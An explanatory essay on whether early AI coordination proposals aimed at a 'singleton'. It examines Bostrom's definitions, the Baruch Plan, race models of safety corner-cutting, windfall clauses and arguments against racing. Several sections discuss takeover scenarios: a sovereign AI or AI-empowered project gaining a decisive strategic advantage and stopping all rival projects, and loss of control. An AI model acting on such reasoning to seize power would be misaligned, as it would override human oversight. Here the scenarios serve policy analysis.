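# Did Early AI Coordination Proposals Aim at a Singleton?

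## What a singleton is, and how to tell whether a plan accepts many lasting powers

Before 2019, people who expected AI to overtake human abilities proposed several plans for rival developers to cooperate instead of racing. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014 that anyone developing superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity. He and others also discussed pooling efforts in one project run jointly by several states. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building such AI first, it would stop competing with that rival and help it. Bostrom calls a world with one decision-maker at the top a "singleton", and it is not obvious which of these plans led to one. The answer bears on a common criticism that early AI safety work pictured one dominant AI and neglected the dangers of a world with many.

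Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine such machines becoming cheap enough to replace almost all human labour, including scientific research. Superintelligence is general AI whose cognitive abilities greatly exceed those of humans. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), following Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and otherwise, big enough for its holder to dominate the world. In a multipolar outcome, several independent powers persist after advanced AI arrives, and none has such a lead or can overrule the rest.

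### Bostrom's note of 2005

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member. He applied it to a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". In his definition, the agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The domain has to include everyone within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were close enough to interfere.

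Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count the cultures and their values together as an "agency", and so as a singleton. He would also count a moral code that enforces itself, if it is prescriptive enough to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way. In his account, followers of the code give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents have adopted it and can tell who complies, holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone.

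A singleton can also be diverse inside. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, whose citizens pursue incompatible aims under one state. A superintelligent singleton might do nothing except guarantee security or perform some other minimal function of government, and be almost invisible to the people living under it. An ordinary world government is therefore only one type of singleton among many. On Bostrom's account, all the types share the ability to solve global coordination problems, which are roughly situations where each party does what is sensible for itself and the result is bad for everyone.

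That ability is also Bostrom's main reason for wanting a singleton, provided it is a good one. He allows that singletons can be good, bad or neutral. Without a singleton, states may arm against each other until they use the weapons, and the arming is expensive even if they never do. A model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts that settlers racing each other into space may burn up the resources they find there. A state, an elite or a single person with a sudden technological lead may use it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. Bostrom concedes that the winner might then form a singleton too, and a less fair one than people could have set up in advance. Evolution among competing agents may also lead to a world that nobody would want, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits are advantageous.

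The case against a singleton is mostly about what happens if it fails. A state that goes bad today damages itself and its neighbours, whereas a singleton that goes bad would ruin a whole civilization. Several things now limit the harm a ruinous government can do. Better-run rivals overtake it, foreigners intervene, people emigrate, inventions arrive from abroad, and reformers can point to a better life in a neighbouring country. A singleton would have no outside societies to limit its harm in these ways. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within itself for that reason. He also mentions two other drawbacks, extra bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while other powers can still fight back, though he notes that trying to prevent one can be dangerous as well.

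Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Part of his evidence is the trend toward larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and now international bodies. This argument is loose, since the trend could also stop at a handful of blocs. The rest of his evidence concerns technology. Surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might make a singleton easier to form, while widespread cryptography might make some centralized kinds harder. He sketches two routes to a singleton. In the first, a single agency gets a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and stops others from catching up. In the second, support builds gradually as coordination problems get worse, perhaps after a catastrophe, much as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out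 of world wars. A singleton could therefore form by conquest or by consent, and Bostrom thought that once formed it might be stable forever.

### A broad sense and a narrow one

Proposals become hard to classify once a self-enforcing moral code can count as a singleton. By 2014, Bostrom had loosened the definition further. A singleton could now be "a strong set of global norms that include effective provisions for their own enforcement", and *Superintelligence* required only an agency of some kind that could solve every major global coordination problem. In 2005, that ability was something all singletons shared. The book made it the whole definition and dropped control over taxes and territory.

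Suppose the only ten states able to build advanced AI sign a treaty with inspection so good that nobody can cheat, then use the same machinery for the world's other great problems. They have formed a singleton in this broad sense, even though each keeps its own army, taxes and AI laboratories. Any coordination strong enough to solve global problems is then a singleton, so asking whether the early proposals aimed at one amounts to asking whether they were serious. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, sets the bar at humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent", which does not help much because the answer depends on how roughly.

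The question stays open if "singleton" is used in a narrower sense, to mean one project, one government or one AI that controls the outcome. Shared rules among powers that remain independent do not count. The ten states are not a singleton in this sense as long as no single body can overrule them. Bostrom does not make this distinction, so it would be unfair to assume he means the narrow sense every time he uses the word.

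A passage in the paper by Bostrom and colleagues shows how much the two senses of "singleton" can differ. They consider what to do if new technology raises the risk of a catastrophic failure of coordination, for instance because someone invents a cheap doomsday device. One response is to improve existing global governance and strengthen norms of cooperation. Another is to prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use, if necessary, to stabilize the world. Either response, carried far enough, leads to a singleton in the broad sense, but only the second points to one in the narrow sense. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word alone which of the two an author is recommending.

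### Aiming at one, producing one, expecting one

Even once the meaning of "singleton" is fixed, "this was a plan for a singleton" can mean three things, and each needs different evidence. It can mean that the proposer aimed at one, which statements of purpose mostly settle. It can mean that the proposal would have produced one, whatever the proposer wanted, and checking this requires working through the mechanism. Or it can mean that the proposer assumed a singleton was coming anyway and tried to make it fairer, which requires examining the forecast.

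A plan's result can differ from its aim. During the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated threatening or launching a nuclear first strike. Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that the United States could in theory have created a singleton this way, by destroying the industrial base of any nuclear programme that a rival began. Russell's advice would have led to American supremacy, but it is much less clear that this was his aim, since he had long been active in anti-war movements and later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons.

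Expecting a single winner can be hard to distinguish from wanting one. Someone who thinks one project will win regardless has good reason to argue about who should share the benefits, and that argument can look like support for a single winner. Bostrom did have reasons to think a large lead was possible. In an example from his book, a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence. It takes nine months to reach the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to finish. Even a six-month head start would then be decisive, because the leading project would finish three months before its rival reached the nine-month mark.

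Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting view to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, doubted that this would happen. He argued that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. If no such lead was coming, a plan meant to soften a supposedly inevitable monopoly may really have been a plan to create one that could have been avoided.

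### Five questions, tried on the Baruch Plan

Words like "cooperative" and "international" do not reveal where a plan leads. It is more useful to ask:

1. How many may build the technology: anyone, a few, one, or nobody?
2. Who is excluded, and what happens to them if they build it anyway?
3. Who controls the result?
4. How long does the arrangement last, and can a member leave?
5. Whose values does it serve?

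Whether a plan aims at a singleton depends mostly on who would hold control and for how long. A single body that controls everything that matters, with no way out, is a singleton in the narrow sense even if every state agreed to it. A joint project that hands its results back to its members after ten years probably is not. The number of builders can mislead, since a total ban allows no builders but is compatible with any number of independent powers. Values don't directly affect how many powers there are, but they help distinguish a proposer who wanted a monopoly from one who only wanted to civilize it.

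The test works on plans much older than these AI proposals. In March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which has a chapter titled "The Elimination of International Rivalry". The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants behind it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants started from the assumption that inspection alone would not be enough, so an international body would have to run the dangerous parts of the industry itself. Bernard Baruch, a financier and the American representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan stricter and presented it on 14 June in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

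Under the Baruch Plan, no state could build atomic bombs, and the United States would dispose of those it had. An International Atomic Development Authority would have the "sole and exclusive right" to do research on atomic explosives. It would also own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and control the world's uranium and thorium. Baruch gave two reasons for the monopoly. First, the Authority could not recognize cheating if it knew less than the cheats. Second, if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, an inspector who found one in other hands would know it was a violation without having to determine its purpose.

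The exclusion applied to activities, and it applied equally to every country. Nations could still run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generate power under licence from the Authority. For anything beyond that, Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment". His list of offences covered possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's plants, interfering with its work, and running dangerous projects without a licence. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty against itself. Baruch proposed removing the veto for these violations and said he was concerned with no others.

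Control is less straightforward. The Authority formally had it, with an international staff where possible, and national atomic agencies would answer to it as far as its work required. But the March report had called for spreading the reactors and factories among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if the Authority or the UN itself broke down, no state would be far ahead of the others. Baruch kept the dispersal, and he reckoned that a government that seized one of these plants might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The planners therefore knew that there would still be a set of independent powers under the single Authority, some of them perhaps a year from a weapon.

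Control of the Authority was also an issue, because Stalin could see that the Soviet Union and its allies would be outvoted in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. Zaidi and Dafoe think the quarrel over the veto probably didn't matter, because the threat of war was the only real sanction if the agreement broke down, whatever the voting rules.

Zaidi and Dafoe find a subtler American advantage in the timetable. Once complete, the plan would have bound everyone indefinitely, since Baruch set no end date and his outline has no provision for leaving. But it was to take effect in stages, beginning with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up little until later. The Americans could therefore abandon the process partway through without losing much, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

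As for values, Baruch spoke of the common good and of the peoples of the world, but Moscow saw a plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) puts the worry, might have locked in the American lead, if only briefly. Prominent American officials increasingly felt that their country could and should keep its monopoly. By mid-1946, on Zaidi and Dafoe's reading, the administration had given up whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Soviet motives were no better. The documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

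The Soviet counterproposal, which the diplomat Andrei Gromyko presented on 19 June, took nearly the opposite approach. Every state would renounce atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. But each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. The plan therefore left independent powers in place under shared rules, with very little to enforce them. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council and tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

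The world instead got a series of partial measures, beginning with the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) recounts in drawing lessons for superintelligent AI. The five questions have very different answers under the 1968 treaty, whose text is in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office). States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons, which in practice means five countries. All other parties promise not to acquire any and accept safeguards on their peaceful nuclear industry. Each armed state controls its own arsenal. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, but any of them can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

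The nuclear-weapon states in the treaty even still have a veto over amendments, since none can pass without all their votes. The unarmed parties got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a general promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. NTI's *understanding the text of the treaty* describes the commitment to disarm as vague and undefined, without a clear timeline. This arrangement is clearly not a singleton in the narrow sense, and it hardly counts as one in the broad sense either, since India, Pakistan and North Korea all went on to test bombs.

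The Baruch Plan is harder to classify. Bostrom describes a benign way in which the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton: bargaining for a UN with no vetoes, a nuclear monopoly of its own, and a mandate to stop anyone else from arming. He treats the Baruch Plan as a version of this, but the plan Baruch presented was more modest. His Authority had no say over taxes or territory, was to interfere as little as possible with economic arrangements inside countries, and had no armed force. Harold Stassen, an American politician, had proposed something nearer to Bostrom's description in 1945, a UN air force with nuclear weapons. Musto (2020) recounts in *Atoms for Police* that the Truman administration rejected the idea partly because it threatened the American monopoly. Baruch said he hoped that control of the bomb would lead to control of other weapons and to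 the end of war, but his plan included no mechanism for achieving either. If we take him at his word, he aimed at a single owner for one dangerous technology in a world that would still have many states.

Whether the plan would have produced a singleton anyway depends on how much power the technology gives whoever controls it, and here bombs may be a poor guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can reliably strike back after an attack, but they see no obvious plateau for AI. An Authority with sole rights over atomic explosives would have shared the world with large armies that it did not command. If a similar body had the sole right to build superintelligence, and that brought a decisive strategic advantage, other states would stay independent only for as long as it let them.

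## Why fewer competing projects looked safer

People can want fewer AI projects without wanting one power in charge. Early writers on AI safety had two reasons of this kind. Competing developers may cut safety measures to finish first, and even if none do, each extra project adds another chance of a catastrophic accident. Rivals can make a race safer by getting along better while staying separate, but the risk of accidents is a reason to want someone who can stop everyone else from building.

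### A race with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed the worry about competition as a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

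After that, only the winner's precautions matter. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors note that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but leave that case aside. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

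Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader would like to be completely safe, since it gains nothing from an AI that causes a disaster. But if the leader's safety level is s, the rival can overtake it by setting its own safety slightly more than d lower. The rival then gets just under s − d, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. It gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − d is no more than (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result with only a brief justification.

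Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader tried for 0.6, the rival could win with an expected payoff of almost 0.4 by setting its safety just below that level, compared with 0.3 if it lost. When the leader chooses 0.4, the rival has no reason to try to win, because it would have to go below 0.2 and it gets 0.2 by losing. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a safety of 0.8. If the two teams merge, the merged team has no rival and chooses full safety.

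With more than two teams, the effect of a merger in this model depends on which teams merge, and a merger among teams that are behind can make the race more dangerous. Imagine three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and enmity of 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety is again 0.4. If the top two merge and keep the better team's capability, the lead grows to 0.6 and the new leader can be fully safe. If the second and third merge instead and stay at 0.7, nothing changes. But if pooling their talent raises them to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the leader's safety drops to 0.2.

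### The number of teams, enmity and information

To get general results, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, the race depends almost entirely on how much each team skimps, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

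They solve the model for three states of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. They thought this was close to the real situation in AI research, where organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. With n teams, each then chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. The formulas for the other cases are longer. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

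| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

Nobody knows what μ or e would be for real developers, so the percentages are more useful as comparisons than as forecasts. When five bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the risk is 83%. Removing three of them lowers it to 67%, and so does keeping all five and halving their enmity. When no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, the formula for safety contains enmity and the number of teams only as a product, so halving either has the same effect.

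This makes it hard to read the model as an argument for a single project. Armstrong and colleagues did recommend encouraging groups to merge, which they considered the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But merging into joint projects was only one of the ways they listed to reduce enmity, along with building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and agreeing on common aims. They also suggested steering research toward approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

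Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and a weak team is unlikely to win against four others. But Armstrong and colleagues thought breaking up teams would help only in very specific situations. More recent work also supports the general worry about having more teams. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation moves a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed.

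Surprisingly, the 2013 model implies that teams are safest when they know nothing about their rivals' progress, because a team that knows a rival is right behind it has more reason to cut corners. Most later models gave the opposite result. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), publicly revealing capabilities reduces risk except when the race is highly rivalrous and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The 2013 result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own advice to build trust, and Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Any treaty that relies on inspection would have the same difficulty.

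### Does safety really slow a developer down?

The argument so far assumes that precautions slow development. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted this in a comment printed in *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of Katja Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and mainly useful for probing assumptions. Customers might reward careful companies, and many researchers might care about safety for its own sake. If the field moved toward AI that works with people over long periods, safety and capability might even support each other.

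To put his objection into the model, suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit. In the two-team example with enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety then rises from 0.4 to 0.8, just as it would if its lead had doubled. If precautions don't slow a team at all, the leader chooses full safety no matter how many rivals it has or how strong the enmity between teams is, so competition is no reason to want fewer projects.

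How far Brundage is right probably depends on the precaution. A product that fails less often is both safer and easier to sell. But a developer that holds back a finished system for six months of testing loses six months, and this kind of precaution matters most if the first AI decides everything. One member of the reading group replied to Brundage that people should concentrate on cases where incentives work against safety, since good incentives help without anyone's effort. That is sensible advice about where to work, but it doesn't establish how common those cases are, which anyone who wants to concentrate AI in fewer hands needs to know.

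Experiments can at least test how people behave when the trade-off exists. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) found that participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also reacted to what their opponent had just done. This fits the 2013 model, in which the rival's willingness to cut corners limits the leader's safety. But the experiment made unsafe development faster by design, so its result doesn't answer Brundage.

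### What happens after someone wins

The race in the 2013 model ends with the first AI. The model represents the losers' future with a single number, 1 − e, whether they live under the winner or alongside it. It includes no second AI, later accidents or bargaining. It therefore cannot represent a lasting multipolar outcome or show whether one would be safe or dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, but they did not argue that a single winner would be good.

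Rivals can greatly reduce enmity even within a winner-takes-all race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise that the winner will give a share of the prize to good causes. Losing then hurts less, because part of the prize goes to things the losers value too. If the two teams in the earlier example each pledge half the prize to causes they value as highly as their own success, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the leader's safety doubles to 0.8, without either team giving up its project. If they regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, safety still rises to 0.64.

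The weak point is enforcement, because a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that firms have a strong incentive to find credible ways to commit themselves. That incentive doesn't guarantee that such ways exist, and a promise made beforehand becomes less reliable as the winner's advantage becomes more decisive.

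Other models drop the assumption of a single winner. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share the market in proportion to their speed, and only teams that took risks lose their benefits in a disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states and finds that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be sure the race can be won.

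*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes even closer to a world of lasting rivals. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while a safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level with each other and not too far above the threshold, they can both pause to let safety catch up. Neither has to buy, join or defeat the other. They could also race, even if safety advances almost as fast as they can. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes a similar game in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to sustain an agreement to hold back, although ignorance made the one-off race safer.

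### Each project as another chance of disaster

The worry about accidents applies even if nobody is racing. Dewey (2015), in *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*, considers what happens if AI can go very quickly from modest abilities to superintelligence. If each AI project carries some risk of an existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of survival falls exponentially until something ends the period of risk. At an illustrative 5% risk per project, the chance of surviving ten projects is about 60%, and the chance of surviving fifty is about 8%.

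That calculation assumes that the risks are independent and constant, and both assumptions could be wrong. If all projects use the same method, and there is a 5% chance that the method is fatally flawed, then fifty projects might be hardly more dangerous than one. Developers may also learn from each other. If the first project carries a 5% risk and each later project's risk is a tenth lower than the one before, the chance of survival levels off at about 60%. Dewey had reason to be less hopeful about learning, since he thought many projects might be unable or unwilling to make the investments that robust control requires.

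Having only one project doesn't solve the problem either. Dewey (2014), in *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, warned that accidental catastrophe through misuse becomes likely over many uses of a powerful system. Small risks add up when a single project keeps taking them, just as they do across a series of competitors.

Dewey found four classes of strategy that could plausibly end the risk period: international coordination, a sovereign AI, an AI-empowered project, and some other decisive technological advantage. "Sovereign AI" usually means an AI that acts on its own judgement in pursuit of broad goals. An AI-empowered project is a group of people who use AI to gain a commanding position. Any of the last three strategies could let one agent stop everyone else from building dangerous systems, which is close to a singleton in the narrow sense.

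Dewey lists international coordination as an alternative, so he evidently did not think safety required a single controlling project. But coordination would have to achieve much the same thing. If each project carries a 5% risk, the chance of survival falls below half after 14 projects. A treaty that cut the number of risky projects from one a year to one a decade would extend that period from 14 years to 140. The extra time would be very valuable, and people might use it to solve the control problem, but the treaty alone would not end the danger.

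To do that, states would have to stop every dangerous project, or make every project safe, for as long as the risk lasted. An arrangement that strong would resemble Bostrom's broad singleton, at least with respect to AI. It would not need to control anything else, and its members could remain independent powers. Coordination can therefore replace a single ruler, but someone still has to be able to stop a state or company that refuses to cooperate.

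### Whether everyone has to agree

In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, published seven years before Dewey's chapter, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how much cooperation they need. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large group, such as voters or countries, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, determination and money in one place. Yudkowsky thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing politics worldwide.

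The kind of coordination needed depends on what AI turns out to be like. If no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, a majority of well-designed AIs may be able to keep the rest in check. Researchers could copy each other's successes, and laws could require them to report their safety strategies. In describing this scenario, Yudkowsky considered a world with many AIs.

He thought it more likely, though, that AI would make sharp jumps in intelligence, so that the first system past some threshold would decide the outcome. In that case a local strategy could work, provided somebody built a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one. He also argued for preparing for this case as a precaution. If the jumps never came, people could switch to a majoritarian strategy and would still have the technical work, but a plan that relied on gradual progress would fail catastrophically if a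 jump came. Someone could accept this argument about what to prepare for and still hope for a world with many powers.

In the worst case, a single bad AI can destroy everyone despite the efforts of the good ones, and nobody can stop people from building one AI after another. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up, which is much the same idea as Dewey's decaying chance of survival. Only unanimous cooperation would help, and Yudkowsky thought that was impossible. He thought slowing down a dangerous technology was difficult and required most people to cooperate, while halting one usually required everyone.

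By this reasoning, Dewey's international coordination looks hopeless whenever a single defector can ruin it, but enforcement reduces the number of states that have to agree. If most states can find a forbidden project and shut it down, they don't need the builder's consent, so a majority can do what seemed to require unanimity. Baruch demanded certain punishment without a veto for this reason. The majority must then be strong enough to overrule any holdout on this one subject, and a sufficiently powerful holdout may not give in.

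### The case against trying to win

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government seeking safety by building superintelligence first and then stopping everyone else would defeat its own purpose. The case for an American race against China assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. If those assumptions hold, a country that sees its rival getting close has good reason to attack the rival's data centres before the rival finishes. Secrecy doesn't easily solve this, because a country that can't steal its rival's work has more reason to use force, while one that can steal it keeps up.

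A state that gets through this stage still has to control the system it has built. A decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in ability, because other states could keep pace with gradual progress. But a rapid jump leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If control succeeds, the few people in charge of the system gain the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, although protecting democracy is one of the main reasons people give for racing.

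Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states are in a trust dilemma, where each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. The paper's example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The printed table seems to have the other two payoffs reversed, since it rewards a state for holding back while its rival races. The game described in the text needs 2 for the state that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind. With those numbers, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman can therefore argue that verification doesn't have to be perfect. They also think it is feasible, since the necessary data centres would be hard to hide,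 but they admit that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

The argument depends heavily on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states care above all about their own survival. A government that values supremacy for its own sake, or is confident that it can control the technology, may prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Two states that both prefer restraint can still end up racing if neither trusts the other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

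If the trust dilemma is the right description, though, the safest number of superintelligence projects is zero, and reaching zero does not require the states to merge or put one of them in charge.

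## The common good principle

Bostrom's own proposal for cooperation, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, was that superintelligence should serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and that people should develop it "only for the benefit of all of humanity". He called this the common good principle. It does not specify how many projects there should be, and it leaves much else open.

The principle applies only to superintelligence, so a company selling translation software has no duty under it. It doesn't oblige anyone to build superintelligence or bar any particular party from doing so. Bostrom explicitly allowed commercial incentives, although the word "only" seems to rule out private gain. In his example of how a firm could comply, shareholders may keep up to a trillion dollars a year.

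"All of humanity" means that everyone must get something, though not necessarily an equal share. Bostrom's moral argument is that fairness entitles everyone to part of the gains, because a superintelligence project endangers everybody on the planet, including people who never agreed to it. Someone can accept this without thinking that people should be equally rich. People can also benefit from a project without having a say in it, just as tenants can benefit from how a landlord runs their building without voting on anything.

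"Widely shared ethical ideals" is the vaguest phrase in the principle. Some people's ideals will not be widely shared, and the principle has no rule for conflicts between popular ideals, such as liberty and equality. Popular ideals can also be wrong. In the previous chapter, Bostrom points out that law and custom supported slavery in the American South only 150 years earlier, and that people today are very likely making grave moral mistakes too. Perhaps he meant ideals that people would still hold after careful reflection, but the wording doesn't require that.

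The principle has no rules about how many projects there may be, who controls the result, how anyone would check compliance, or what happens to violators. Bostrom knew it was vague, but thought a vague version might be a good starting point that people would eventually have to sharpen into specific, verifiable requirements.

### Why adopt it before anyone is winning

Bostrom wanted people to commit to the principle early because nobody yet knew which project would succeed. He called this uncertainty a veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. At that stage, a promise to share the benefits works like insurance against someone else's project winning.

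Suppose ten developers have equal chances of winning a prize of 100, and each values a sum at its square root, so that 100 is worth only ten times as much as 1. If the winner keeps everything, each developer has a one-in-ten chance of something it values at 10, which is worth 1 on average. If they split the prize equally, each gets 10, which it values at about 3.2, so all of them do better by agreeing to share. But if one developer later decides that its chance has risen to one in three, trying to win everything is worth about 3.3 to it, and it no longer wants the deal.

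Sharing with all of humanity would leave each developer far less than a tenth. Bostrom answers that even a tiny share would be enormous. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one vacant galaxy for every living person, and most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. He admits there are exceptions. People who each want to be the richest cannot all succeed, however much there is to share. A utilitarian might value a billion galaxies exactly a billion times as much as one, because they could hold a billion times as many happy lives, and so would see no advantage in a guaranteed share.

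Bostrom also expected that a promise to share would give people less reason to fight over who builds the first superintelligence. Bova and colleagues later modelled this effect.

Bostrom thought a formal worldwide agreement was premature. It would be hard to reach before many more people took superintelligence seriously, and close collaboration might speed up AI before anyone knew how to control it. A moral norm avoided both problems. Responsible people and organizations could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could later write it into laws and treaties.

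The norm would work only if the leader still followed it after gaining an advantage. A participant in the reading group *Superintelligence 28* predicted that everyone would favour the principle until somebody pulled ahead, and that the leader would then be unlikely to share, particularly with competitors or enemies. Starting early gives a norm more time to gain acceptance, but the leader would still be tempted to keep everything. Bostrom conceded that pious words would not make a dangerous technology safe, though he hoped that people who professed the principle might gradually come to believe it.

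### How a firm could comply

Bostrom suggested that a private firm could share the benefits through a "windfall clause". The firm would promise that profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, go to its shareholders and other claimants as usual. Anything above the ceiling would go to all of humanity, either in equal shares or according to some other universal moral standard.

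Suppose a firm with this ceiling builds superintelligence and makes a $9 trillion profit in a year. The shareholders keep the first trillion. The other $8 trillion, divided among 8 billion people, comes to $1,000 each. If the firm makes $1.2 trillion, everyone gets $25, and if it makes $900 billion, it owes nothing.

Bostrom considered the promise almost costless, because any given firm is extremely unlikely to earn so much and managers ordinarily ignore such remote possibilities. But the expected cost depends on the odds. A one-in-a-million chance of having to give away $8 trillion has an expected cost of $8 million. At one in a hundred, the expected cost is $80 billion, and shareholders would probably object. The clause is cheapest to sign when superintelligence seems furthest away, which is another reason to start early.

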